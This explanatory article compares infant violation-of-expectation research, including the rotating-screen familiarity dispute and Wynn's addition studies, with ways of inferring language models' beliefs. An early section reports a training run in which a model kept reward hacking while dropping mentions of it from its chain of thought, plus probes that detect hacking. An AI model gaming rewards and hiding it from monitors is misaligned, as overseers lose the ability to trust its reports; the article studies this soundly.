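# Inferring What a Model Believes from Indirect Measures: Lessons from Infant Research

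## Measuring belief without asking

An indirect measure of belief is a response from which a researcher infers what a subject believes without asking the subject. Developmental psychologists have relied on such measures for decades because infants cannot describe what they expect. They usually time how long an infant looks at an event and take longer looking as a clue that the event broke an expectation, meaning a belief about what will happen next or what an event should look like. Researchers in artificial intelligence now draw similar inferences about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Unlike infants, language models readily answer questions about their beliefs, but training shapes those answers, and they may not match whatever inside the model drives its behaviour.

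"Belief" is a contentious word to apply to a four-month-old, and more so to a computer program. The inferences only require a belief to be a state that carries information about the world and guides behaviour. A driver who slows down before a bend she cannot yet see has such a state. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they are not beliefs because they don't guide anything the tree does. Some philosophers require more than this, but they disagree about what else is needed.

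### When reports and actions mislead

Many current language models write out a "chain of thought", reasoning in ordinary language, before they give an answer. Safety researchers read this text for signs of trouble, such as talk of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without doing what the task's designers wanted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's public account of its safety work on that model, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning itself.

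Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that, over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

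In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, removed the words. But it was only one small run, outside the training of any production model, and counting terms is a crude way to measure how much a text discloses. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quoted Google's passage and added that Gemini models are better able than OpenAI's to control what their chain of thought contains. The problem can also occur without an accident. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported that written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

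Researchers can try to infer infants' beliefs from their actions instead of from reports, but actions can mislead too. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than eight or nine months typically do not search for an object after watching someone hide it. He concluded that they do not yet represent the object as continuing to exist. In the 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower objected that the infants might simply lack the motor skill to search (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*). To avoid this problem, a test of the belief would have to not require infants to search.

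### Looking time

Looking is one of the few things young infants do well. Robert Fantz pioneered the study of it in the late 1950s, and some later methods use habituation, the decline in looking as the same event is repeated. In a typical experiment the infant controls the length of each trial, which ends when she looks away for more than a second or two. According to *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007), the standard rule is to repeat the event until average looking over three successive trials has fallen to half the average of the first three. An infant who begins with looks of 20, 16 and 12 seconds, an average of 16, reaches the criterion when three trials in a row average 8. The researcher then changes the event. If the infant's looking recovers relative to that of infants who see no change, she has dishabituated.

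Dishabituation shows that the infant remembered the old event and distinguished the new one from it. If her looking doesn't recover, she may have forgotten the old event, failed to distinguish the two, or noticed the difference but had no preference. Aslin points out that, for this reason, only positive results tend to be published.

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation experiments in the 1980s, beginning with a study of a rotating screen and a hidden box. The researcher compares an infant's responses to two matched events, one that fits an expectation the infant may have and one that violates it. Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon, for example, showed infants of four and a half months a gloved hand that released a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside the platform. In both events the box stayed where it was. The infants looked longer at the box in mid-air, as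 they should if they expected it to fall. When the hand kept hold of the box in the same two positions, the difference in looking time disappeared.

These infants saw no habituation trials, although the method grew out of habituation experiments. A habituation experiment creates the difference it measures by making one event familiar. A violation-of-expectation experiment relies on what infants already know or what the researcher has just shown them, and any earlier trials serve mainly to help them follow the events. Margoni and colleagues, who draw this distinction, are not neutral. Baillargeon, one of the colleagues, helped devise the method, and they say openly that they favour explanations that credit infants with expectations.

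### What a language model makes available

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token, or piece of text. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that a model receives text as chunks of characters that often occur together, rather than as single letters, so "100" may arrive as one indivisible symbol. To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The first phase of training adjusts the numbers so that the network gives more probability to the tokens that come next in a vast body of text. Later phases reward some responses over others, which also shapes how the model talks about itself.

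A language model turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of calculation. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token. This list, called an activation, is a vector that represents the network's state at that layer and position. Nobody designs the individual numbers to mean anything, and most have no obvious meaning on inspection.

Researchers derive several indirect measures of belief from a model's predictions and activations. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, so it is near zero if that probability was close to one and large if it was low. For models that predict video, the counterpart is prediction error, the distance between the model's prediction and the input it then received. A probe is a small, separately trained classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from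 the model's activations. An activation shift is the difference between a model's activations in two conditions or at two times, such as before and after it reads a piece of news.

A probe could in principle detect information that a chain of thought leaves out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and the company built probes to detect it as a model runs. The word "know" in the title goes beyond what was measured, because the signal might represent the fact that the model is cheating, or it might reflect some feature of the tasks on which cheating is easy.

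### The four steps of the inference

Researchers infer beliefs in infants and neural networks through the same four steps, any of which can fail while the other three are sound. The researcher builds a contrast, such as a supported box and an unsupported one, and records a response. She then assumes a linking hypothesis, a rule that connects the unobserved state to the response, such as that infants look longer when their expectations are violated. Finally, she attributes a belief to the subject.

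Aslin opens his essay with a scene that can illustrate how to measure belief without asking. On election night, a candidate who has won in a landslide steps out from behind a curtain to speak to a crowded room. Three of the people watching wear eye-trackers: a security guard, the candidate's husband and a member of the opposing party. To extend Aslin's scene, suppose a researcher wants to know which of the three had expected her to win, but can't ask them.

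The researcher needs a contrast, so she compares how long they look during this victory speech with how long they look during a concession speech on another occasion. But a victory comes with cheering and confetti, and people look at bright, moving things whatever they expected, so the two events differ in more than whether people expected them. Needham and Baillargeon's version with the hand still holding the box guards against this kind of problem, since an infant who merely liked to look at boxes in mid-air would have looked longer there too. A test on a language model can have the same problem. If the text "she let go of the box and it" makes "fell" more probable than "rose", the model may represent something about gravity, or "fell" may simply be more common after phrases of that sort.

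When the candidate appears, all three watchers fix on her face for the same length of time. The guard then starts to scan the faces and hands of the people around her. A researcher who recorded just the first moments would find no difference between the three, and one who recorded only total looking time for the whole speech would lose the order of events. Aslin criticizes infant laboratories for this, because they have generally kept one duration per trial and discarded the number and sequence of separate glances. The total doesn't distinguish active inspection from blank stares. Averaging surprisal over a whole paragraph can likewise hide the one word at which the model's prediction went wrong.

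Suppose a researcher has a perfect recording of where people look after an election, and assumes that they look longer at the winner's face when the result surprises them. Her husband looks for a long time because he is enjoying her success, and her rival looks for just as long because he is studying her for the next election. The guard may be astonished but looks elsewhere because he is working. The researcher can't tell these causes apart from looking time alone. Aslin contrasts this with tests of whether an infant can see a pattern, in which the researcher shows the pattern beside a blank and gradually makes it harder to see. Accuracy falls from perhaps 90% to 50%, which is chance, so the response tracks visibility by degrees. Looking times after habituation have no comparable scale, and a difference between them is either statistically significant or not. Yet psychologists have described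 such differences as surprise, reasoning, number sense and much else. Aslin advises choosing the most conservative link between looking and its cause that fits the data, and trusting a pattern across many experiments over any single result.

Even when a long look does reflect surprise, researchers can misidentify the belief behind it. The rival may have expected her to win narrowly and been surprised by the landslide. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by giving subjects information that should remove one particular surprise. Baillargeon and Marcia Graber used this approach with infants of five and a half months, who watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The infants looked longer when a tall rabbit did not appear in the window than when a short one did not. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, which suggested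 that one rabbit could stop behind it and another come out. These infants looked equally at both events. A simple preference for tall rabbits does not easily explain that, although the result leaves open exactly how the infants represented what happened behind the screen.

The standard warning about this last step comes from animal research. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems. His reliable responses turned out to depend on cues to the right answers that his owner was unconsciously giving him, not on the sums.

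### From infants to language models

*Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) explicitly links developmental psychology to the study of language models. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, observed that the models do remarkable things, but that it remains unclear what abstractions support their behaviour. To find out, he proposed that researchers use methods from developmental psychology alongside the usual computational ones. For example, psychologists use novel materials so that past experience cannot supply the answer, and control conditions to test whether a child is relying on a simple association. Both precautions suit language models, which are trained on much of the internet.

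Borrowing from infant research also guards against underestimating what a model can do. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, adopted the idea of task demands, which are difficulties that come from a particular test rather than from the ability under study. Bower objected to Piaget on these grounds. Voudouris and colleagues describe two more cases. Dogs did badly on a test of tracking hidden objects because the container that moved the reward distracted them, but several later measures suggest that they can track such objects. Language models have made mistakes on sums with long numbers partly because of how the text is split into tokens, and their performance improves greatly when researchers reduce that problem.

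Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind told MIT Technology Review, for *Large language models aren't people*, that human psychology tests rest on many assumptions that may not hold for language models. Her objection applies most strongly to the linking hypothesis. Looking time is informative only because an infant can look away when she has had enough. A language model can't choose how long to attend to a token, but its surprisal is calculated directly from the probabilities it computes, so we know that surprisal reflects the model's prediction. We don't know whether a prediction about the next word reveals a belief about the world that the words describe.

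## The rotating-screen experiment and the dispute over familiarity

In the rotating-screen study that began the violation-of-expectation method, infants looked longer at an event that adults would call impossible. But the impossible event also repeated a movement that the infants had just watched many times, and infants sometimes prefer to look at what they have already seen. Psychologists argued for years over whether the infants looked longer because the event was impossible or because the movement was familiar.

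### The 1985 experiment

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested whether infants know that a hidden object still exists, without requiring them to search for it. The test relied on infants also knowing that one solid object cannot move through another. If a screen seems to swing through the space that a hidden box occupies, only an observer who has kept the box in mind has a reason to be surprised.

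Twenty-one infants took part, with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, where a wooden screen lay flat, hinged to the floor. During habituation, with no box on the stage, the screen rotated 180 degrees away from the infant until it lay flat on the other side, then rotated back. A full cycle took about 12 seconds. Each trial lasted at most two minutes, and trials continued until the infant met the standard habituation criterion. Twenty infants met it, after 7.35 trials on average, and the other moved on after the maximum of 14.

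The researchers then placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen, showed it to the infant twice for three seconds, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it touched the box at 120 degrees, and came back down. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone, then returned to reveal the box still standing. The researchers created this illusion with two identical stages and a one-way mirror, switching the lights so that a stage without a box replaced the one with it. Adults who did not know the trick noticed only a brief flicker, which the infants had already seen during habituation.

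Baillargeon and her co-workers reasoned that infants who took no account of the hidden box would look longer at the possible event, because its shorter movement was new, while infants who expected the screen to stop would look longer at the impossible event, even though they had seen its movement before. The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000), in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, put the averages at about 25 seconds for the impossible event and 14 for the possible one.

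Infants might find a longer movement more interesting. To check this, the researchers tested 22 other infants of the same age with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, so that both movements were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds understand that a hidden object continues to exist in its place and that solid objects do not pass through each other. Piaget had thought that infants come to understand the first of these at about nine months.

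Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. This time the screen stopped at 112 degrees in the possible event, and the control condition had no box at all, so infants could not spend the trial staring at it. Twelve infants of four and a half months looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. Twelve control infants looked at the same two movements for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds.

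### Familiarity as a rival explanation

The 1985 prediction depended on the assumption that habituated infants prefer what is new. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) questioned that assumption in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. An infant who is still taking in the 180-degree movement when habituation ends may prefer it to anything new, and only the impossible test event contains that movement. If so, she would look longer at the impossible event whether or not she remembered the box, which makes familiarity a confound.

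Baillargeon's best defence is her control conditions. The control infants went through the same habituation, so if it had made infants prefer the 180-degree movement, the control infants should have preferred it too. Bogartz and colleagues replied that the box at the side of the stage in the 1985 experiment may have distracted infants from the screen. For the 1987 control, which had no box, they argued instead that infants may naturally like the longer movement, but that habituating to it would have cancelled this out.

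This last argument is hard to combine with the familiarity explanation. The argument assumes that habituation left infants tired of the 180-degree movement, while the familiarity explanation assumes that they still wanted more of it. Both could be true of different infants, but not of the same infant at the same moment. A defender of the familiarity explanation could say instead that the box made the scene harder to take in, and that infants prefer familiar things when that happens. That would explain why the preference appeared only when the box was there, but it needs independent evidence.

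The critics also pointed out that the cycles in the 1985 events differed in length. The box was in view for two seconds of every cycle, but a cycle lasted 12 seconds in the impossible event and eight in the possible one. An infant who wanted to see the new box for four seconds would need to watch the impossible event for 24 seconds and the possible one for 16, which is close to what the infants did. Baillargeon had already reduced this difference in 1987 by adding a pause to the possible event, so that the cycles lasted ten and nine seconds. The same infant would then need 20 and 18 seconds. The infants looked for an average of 29.2 and 17.7 seconds, so a wish to see the box does not explain the 1987 result well. As the critics noted, the pause meant that the screen was moving for less of the possible event, but the control infants saw the same pause and looked equally at both movements.

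Two of the critics' other complaints weaken the evidence without explaining it away. The statistical tests treated repeated looks by the same infants as more independent than they were, which can make a difference seem more reliable than it is. The 1985 analysis used 83 degrees of freedom, where the critics thought 20 was correct. The order of events also affected looking times in 1987. Infants who saw the 180-degree event first looked at it for 24.2 seconds and at the shorter event for 14.5, while those who saw the shorter event first looked at both for about 20 seconds. Baillargeon regarded such effects as common in infant research and of little theoretical interest. The critics called the result fragile because it seemed to depend on which event came first. The published averages combine experimental and control infants, so they don't show how much order mattered in the experimental condition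 alone.

### The Hunter and Ames model

The familiarity explanation draws on Hunter and Ames's 1988 model, which Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023), in *ManyBabies 5*, describe as the most influential account of what infants prefer to look at. According to the model, an infant who repeatedly sees the same thing first comes to prefer it to something new. As she keeps looking and takes in more of it, her preference gradually reverses. More exposure brings an infant closer to the reversal, older infants reach it sooner, and more complex material delays it.

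The model is plausible, but it gives only the shape of the curve, not how many seconds of exposure a five-month-old needs before she tires of a rotating screen or how much complexity a box adds. A researcher can therefore conclude that the infants were still early on the curve if they show a familiarity preference, or further along if they show a novelty preference.

Baillargeon's 1987 experiments with infants of three and a half months illustrate the difficulty. Looking times did not differ overall between the events, but she noticed that infants who habituated quickly behaved differently from those who habituated slowly. The nine fast habituators who saw the box looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7. The 11 slow habituators looked for 23.5 and 27.7 seconds, which was not a significant difference. She found much the same pattern in 24 more infants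 who saw a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box.

Whether these results count against the familiarity explanation depends on how speed of learning is weighed against exposure, and the model has no rule for this. If speed of learning matters more, the results count against it, because fast habituators should have learned the 180-degree movement sooner and so been the ones to prefer the new, shorter movement. But fast habituators had also spent less time watching the 180-degree movement, about 181 seconds in total against 255 for the slow habituators. If exposure matters more, they were earlier on the curve, and their preference for the impossible event was a familiarity preference.

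In their reply, Bogartz and colleagues used the model to reconcile results at several ages. Schilling had found that four-month-olds preferred the familiar movement after seven trials and the new one after 12. Five-and-a-half-month-olds switched somewhere between three and seven trials. In work by Baillargeon and others, six-and-a-half-month-olds preferred the impossible event after a single habituation trial but not after several. These results form a sequence by age. Yet some eight-month-olds in another experiment still preferred the familiar movement after as many as 20 trials, and the critics' explanation was that these infants had not fully habituated. Each step is reasonable, but it is hard to say what result the model would have ruled out. Researchers can test the model more fairly by fixing the amount of exposure in advance and predicting which way infants will look.

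### How a crossed design separates the explanations

The original comparison could not show how much of the difference in looking time was due to impossibility, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose infants look at any test event for 16 seconds, plus four seconds if it is impossible, three if its movement is the one they saw during habituation, and one if its movement is the longer, livelier one. An infant who has habituated to the 180-degree movement will look at the impossible event for 24 seconds and at the possible one for 16. The eight-second gap would be the same if impossibility added all eight seconds and familiarity none, or the other way round.

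A crossed design includes every combination of the factors. Half the infants habituate to one movement and half to the other, and then all of them see both movements with and without the box.

| Movement during habituation | 180°, box (impossible) | 120°, box | 180°, no box | 120°, no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 24 s | 16 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| 120° | 21 s | 19 s | 17 s | 19 s |

With the box present, infants look longer at the 180-degree event, by eight seconds in the upper row and two in the lower. Familiarity increases this difference in the upper row and reduces it equally in the lower, so its effect is half the gap between eight and two, or three seconds. Averaging the rows cancels familiarity and leaves five seconds, which combines the effects of impossibility and the livelier movement. Without the box nothing is impossible, and the differences are four seconds and minus two.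 Their average, one second, is the effect of the livelier movement. Subtracting it from five leaves four seconds for impossibility.

The calculation works only if the effects simply add together. If the box draws attention away from the screen, for example, the familiarity of the movement will matter less when the box is there, and the subtraction will give the wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that an impossible event is equally surprising whatever the infant saw beforehand.

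### The crossed experiments

Bogartz and colleagues ran a design of this kind with 36 infants of five and a half months. Twelve habituated to the 180-degree movement without a block, 12 to the 120-degree movement with a block, and 12 to the impossible event itself. All of them then saw those three events and the 120-degree movement without a block, once each. These were the average looking times:

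| Habituation event | 180°, block (impossible) | 120°, block | 180°, no block | 120°, no block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180°, no block | 13.89 s | 18.71 s | 11.04 s | 14.21 s |
| 120°, block | 18.86 s | 10.39 s | 20.35 s | 16.44 s |
| 180°, block (impossible) | 12.09 s | 17.60 s | 13.33 s | 20.11 s |

The top row contains the original comparison. Infants looked longer at the possible event (18.71 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.89 seconds), the reverse of the original result, although the difference was not significant. Across the table, infants tended to look longest when both the movement and the presence of the block had changed since habituation. A statistical model based on these two changes fitted the data well, and adding a term for impossibility did not improve it (p = 0.92).

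The subtraction from the invented example gives an impossibility effect of about −1.7 seconds in the top row, 4.6 in the middle and 1.3 at the bottom. The middle figure is high in large part because infants looked for 10.39 seconds at the exact event they had habituated to. With only 12 infants in each group, these figures are too unstable to show an effect of impossibility, but they are also weak evidence against a modest one.

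According to the critics' reply, Baillargeon argued that habituating infants to an impossible event could confuse them, and that the study had not repeated her procedure or shown each test event more than once. Aslin, who thought the design of the 1985 study was impeccable, argued that habituating infants to the impossible event tested something different, namely whether brief exposure to such events can override what infants have learned about the physical world. The critics answered that infants should have taken longer to habituate to an event that surprised them, but they took an average of 6.75 trials to habituate to the impossible event and about 7.5 to each of the others. This is a good point against the claim that infants find the event surprising whenever they see it, and calling them confused does not answer it unless confusion has some predictable effect on looking.

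The order of the trials creates a further problem for the top row. The first test event always showed a different movement from the one in habituation, so infants who had habituated to the 180-degree movement never saw the impossible event first. In Baillargeon's 1987 data, seeing the impossible event first had favoured longer looking at it. The analysis allowed for average differences between trials, but it could not show how those infants would have behaved in the other order.

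To find signs of a familiarity preference, Bogartz and colleagues sorted the infants afterwards by which movement they had looked at longer. In the top row, seven had looked longer at the new movement and five at the familiar one. The five looked longer at the impossible event, as infants had in 1985. But they had been selected for looking longer at 180-degree movements, which include the impossible event. The researchers recognised that chance variation could produce such groups, but argued against this explanation by showing that the size and direction of the preference varied with infants' total looking time. Their second experiment provides better evidence because they controlled exposure directly.

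In that experiment, 52 infants of the same age saw either three or seven trials of one movement, without a block. After three trials they looked longer at the familiar movement, whichever it was, and after seven they tended to look longer at the new one. The researchers had predicted this change, and the number of trials had a strong effect. After three trials of the 180-degree movement, infants also looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one, but after seven they looked slightly longer at the possible event.

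So a familiarity preference can produce the 1985 pattern, but it is less clear whether it did so in 1985. The infants in that study were almost the same age as those in the later study, and they had seen more than seven trials on average before the test. If seven trials are enough to remove the familiarity preference, most of them should have lost it. The critics inferred that most of the 1985 infants still preferred the familiar movement, but the main evidence for that is the result they were trying to explain. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different trial lengths and screen speeds.

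In *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, Cashon and Cohen (2000) showed each of 48 infants one of four computer-animated events during habituation, then tested every infant on all four. The events combined each of two screen movements with the presence or absence of a block. Cashon and Cohen found that infants responded to perceptual novelty but found no evidence that they responded to impossibility. The infants who had not reached the habituation criterion tended to look longer at the impossible event, which the critics took as further support for the familiarity explanation.

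Baillargeon objected that the animations may have had too little detail for infants to interpret, and that 20 habituation trials was "a staggering number" for infants of that age. The critics replied that other studies had used as many, and that a fair test of novelty required infants who had fully habituated. The infants' age also makes the negative result hard to interpret, because by eight or nine months infants are beginning to search for hidden objects. Even many psychologists who doubt that five-month-olds represent hidden objects would expect eight-month-olds to be close to doing so. If infants of that age do not look longer at the impossible event, the task may be bad at detecting the belief.

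### Experiments without habituation

If a preference left over from habituation produced the 1985 result, removing the habituation trials should remove the result. Baillargeon had suggested in a 1987 footnote that infants might respond the same way without those trials. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer left them out in 1999, and Bogartz and colleagues report that the infants still looked longer at the impossible event. A familiarity preference created by habituation cannot explain that finding.

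Rivera and her co-workers proposed that infants simply prefer more motion, and did not conclude that they knew about the box. In a second experiment without the box, infants looked longer at a 180-degree movement than at a 112-degree one, but only if they saw the longer movement first. The preference is not general either, because infants in the second experiment by Bogartz and colleagues looked longer at the 120-degree movement after three trials of it. Bogartz and colleagues suggested that infants may respond to the amount of motion when they have no earlier event for comparison, and to familiarity when they do. That may be correct, but it requires one preference to explain the result without habituation and another to explain it with habituation, while Baillargeon could explain both with a single expectation about the box.

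She made a broader version of this argument in 2000. She pointed out that many different experiments suggested that young infants represent hidden objects, and argued that one explanation for all of them was simpler than a separate perceptual explanation for each. Her critics replied that her account was no simpler than theirs, because the knowledge credited to infants also varied from one experiment to the next. The strength of her argument depends on how independent the experiments are. If they share a fault, such as a preference created by habituation, many positive results add little support.

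In 2004, Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner addressed that possible fault by running hidden-object experiments with only test trials. Infants again looked longer at the impossible events, so such results do not always depend on habituation trials that make one of the test events familiar. Needham and Baillargeon's result with the box in mid-air did not depend on such trials either.

The 2004 experiments don't rule out preferences that infants had before the experiment. An impossible event may contain more motion, hide an object for longer or look less like everyday scenes, and only a control matched on those features can rule out such explanations. The 2004 experiments also don't establish why infants in 1985 looked longer at the rotating screen, because results from different events can't remove a confound from the 1985 experiment.

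Even a difference that survived all these controls might not show that infants believe the hidden box still exists. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore suggested in 1998 that infants remember the box in its place and expect to see it whenever that place is visible. When the screen comes down flat and no box is there, what the infant sees does not match what she remembers. Noticing this mismatch requires a memory of the box, but no belief about where it was while the screen hid it. Bogartz and colleagues thought this could be part of the explanation but not all of it, because it did not predict the strong effects of exposure they had found.

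### The evidence for a familiarity preference

The dispute depends on how reliably infants prefer familiar things after brief exposure, and the evidence is mixed. In their reply, Bogartz and colleagues cited experiments by Roder, Bushnell and Sasseville in which infants gradually shifted from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. Kosie and colleagues list other studies that found the same shift and several that found little sign of it. More recently, *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* reported a novelty preference after long exposure but no familiarity preference after short exposure.

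ManyBabies 5 was designed to test the Hunter and Ames model. Its organisers, part of an international network of infant researchers, planned to recruit at least 1,280 infants between three and 15 months old from about 40 laboratories. Each infant sees one picture until she has looked at it for five, ten or 15 seconds. The same picture then appears beside a new one for five seconds, and for another five with their positions swapped. The researchers measure the proportion of her looking time that goes to the new picture. She can complete up to 12 trials, each with a different pair of pictures.

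The pictures come from two sets that infants are unlikely to have seen before. One contains "fribbles", colourful computer-generated figures with either one or four appendages on a body. The other contains fractals, which repeat the same pattern at different scales, either three or nine times. Exposure and complexity vary within each infant, and age varies between infants. In most laboratories, the familiar picture stays on the screen until the infant has looked at it for the set time, so infants who often look away still receive the same exposure.

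Kosie and colleagues released the plan in January 2023. They intended to finish collecting data in June 2024 and submit the results by the end of that year, but do not appear to have published any yet. They calculated that the expected number of infants would give them a 97% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of exposure (0.5 standard deviations) and a 63% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

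The results of *ManyBabies 5* may clarify the Hunter and Ames model without settling the argument about the rotating screen. Its infants look at still pictures for at most 15 seconds before each test, while the five-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated to the 180-degree movement in the crossed experiment had watched it for an average of four minutes. The main analysis also tests only whether the preference for new pictures grows with exposure and age and shrinks with complexity. If the share of looking time spent on the new picture rose from 52% after five seconds to 60% after 15, the prediction about exposure would be correct even though infants had never preferred the familiar picture. The familiarity explanation of the 1985 result depends on infants preferring what is familiar, which in *ManyBabies 5* would mean a share below 50%.

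## Low-level explanations of infant results

A familiarity preference is a low-level explanation, one that explains a result by simple perceptual or statistical features without attributing the belief in question to the infant. Critics have offered such explanations for many infant results besides the rotating screen, including evidence that five-month-olds can add and that 15-month-olds understand false beliefs. Critics and their opponents also disagree about which explanation to prefer when a low-level one and a belief-based one both fit the data.

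### The Haith–Spelke debate

Two developmental psychologists, Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke, debated that question at a conference in April 1997 and published their papers the following year. Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, asked how much of the cognition that researchers report belongs to the infant and how much the theorist has read into the results. Psychologists had developed looking-time methods to study sensation and perception, and they knew that looking varies with familiarity, novelty, recency, predictability and the delay between displays. Haith thought researchers should rule out all such causes before inferring a belief. He wrote that they must "fend off every possible perceptual interpretation" (quoted in Moore and Cocas, 2006, *Perception Precedes Computation*).

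Haith suggested that a sensory trace of an object might last in an infant's visual system after a screen covered the object. An infant with such a trace could notice that the object was missing without having believed it was still there. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, answered that in adults such traces last less than a tenth as long as this explanation required, and that nobody had shown they last longer in infants. The traces also could not explain experiments in which the object stayed hidden for much longer, moved while hidden, or had surfaces that the infant never saw.

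Spelke objected more broadly that no experiment could meet Haith's standard, because every scientific finding has an infinite number of possible interpretations. She did not want cognitive explanations to be accepted by default either. She proposed that anyone who explains a result by a sensory process or a belief should provide evidence for that process or belief, and that the explanation should account for all the relevant findings.

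Spelke is right that nobody can rule out every conceivable alternative, but Haith can still reasonably demand that researchers rule out a process that psychologists already know affects infants. There was some evidence that familiarity preferences affect infants, but none that infants have sensory traces lasting many seconds.

### Addition and subtraction at five months

One study that Haith questioned, Karen Wynn's *Addition and subtraction by human infants* (1992), divided 32 five-month-olds into two groups. Infants in the "1 + 1" group saw one object on a small stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand placed a second object behind the screen. Infants in the "2 − 1" group saw two objects before the screen rose, and then saw the hand take one away. When the screen came down, it revealed either one object or two. A hidden trapdoor let the experimenter produce the wrong number. Each infant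 saw six trials, alternating between the two outcomes.

Wynn repeated the experiment with 16 more infants. Across both experiments, the 1 + 1 group looked at one object for 13.0 seconds on average and at two for 11.9, while the 2 − 1 group looked at one object for 9.6 seconds and at two for 12.7. Both groups looked longer at the wrong answer. In a third experiment, 16 infants saw 1 + 1 produce either two objects or three, and looked at two for 10.0 seconds and at three for 11.9. Wynn concluded that infants can work out the exact results of simple sums and that humans may be born with this ability.

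In Wynn's first two experiments, the wrong answer was always the number of objects the infant had seen just before the screen rose, so an infant who preferred familiar displays would also have looked longer at it. Cohen and Marks (2002), in *How infants process addition and subtraction events*, proposed that infants prefer familiar displays and also look longer when there are more objects. To compare this account with Wynn's, they showed five-month-olds four outcomes instead of two.

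| Event | Objects revealed | If infants calculate the answer | If infants prefer familiar displays and more objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | Long look: wrong | Short look: unfamiliar and empty |
| 1 + 1 | 1 | Long look: wrong | Long look: familiar |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | Short look: correct | Medium look: unfamiliar, two objects |
| 1 + 1 | 3 | Long look: wrong | Longer than for two: unfamiliar, three objects |
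| 2 − 1 | 0 | Long look: wrong | Short look: unfamiliar and empty |
| 2 − 1 | 1 | Short look: correct | Fairly short look: unfamiliar, one object |
| 2 − 1 | 2 | Long look: wrong | Long look: familiar, two objects |
| 2 − 1 | 3 | Long look: wrong | Longer than for one: unfamiliar, three objects |

The surprise and familiarity accounts both fit all of Wynn's comparisons, provided that familiarity adds more looking time than one extra object does. Her averages suggest how large the effects might be, if the wrong answer and a second object each add a fixed number of seconds to a look. The two effects oppose each other in the 1 + 1 group, leaving a difference of 1.1 seconds, and combine in the 2 − 1 group to make 3.1 seconds. The wrong answer must therefore add 2.1 seconds and the second object 1.0, which is about how much longer infants had looked at two objects than at one before the sums began.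 This calculation does not show whether the 2.1 seconds came from surprise or from familiarity.

An empty stage should help separate the accounts, but infants who can add might still look away when there is nothing to see. Cohen and Marks therefore ran two more experiments. In one, they showed infants only the outcomes, and the infants tended to look longer at larger numbers of objects. In the other, they hid one or two objects behind the screen and neither added nor removed any. The infants looked longest when the same number reappeared, even though any other number was impossible. This result fits a familiarity preference, whereas infants who remembered the hidden objects should have looked longer at the impossible numbers.

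### Replies to the familiarity account

In a reply published alongside Cohen and Marks's paper, Wynn objected that they had not reproduced her result. Their infants had looked longer at the wrong answer only in the first block of trials, while hers had done so throughout. Three-quarters of their trials showed impossible outcomes, so the infants might have learned to expect anything. Their infants' preference for more objects also appeared only in the second block, whereas Wynn's infants had preferred three objects to two from the start. Wynn wanted evidence that the four-outcome procedure could detect a violated expectation, since without it the failure to find one is hard to interpret.

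Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, praised Cohen and Marks's study but pointed to other experiments that a familiarity preference could not explain. In one, four-month-olds watched an object pass behind two separate screens, never seeing more than one object at a time. Some infants saw the object cross the gap between the screens, while others saw nothing in the gap, which implied that there were two objects. A familiarity preference should have made both groups look longer when the screens came down and revealed one object, but only the infants who had reason to expect two did so. Moore and Cocas later noted that the original researchers had called some of these differences "weak and unstable", so this evidence is less solid than Carey implied.

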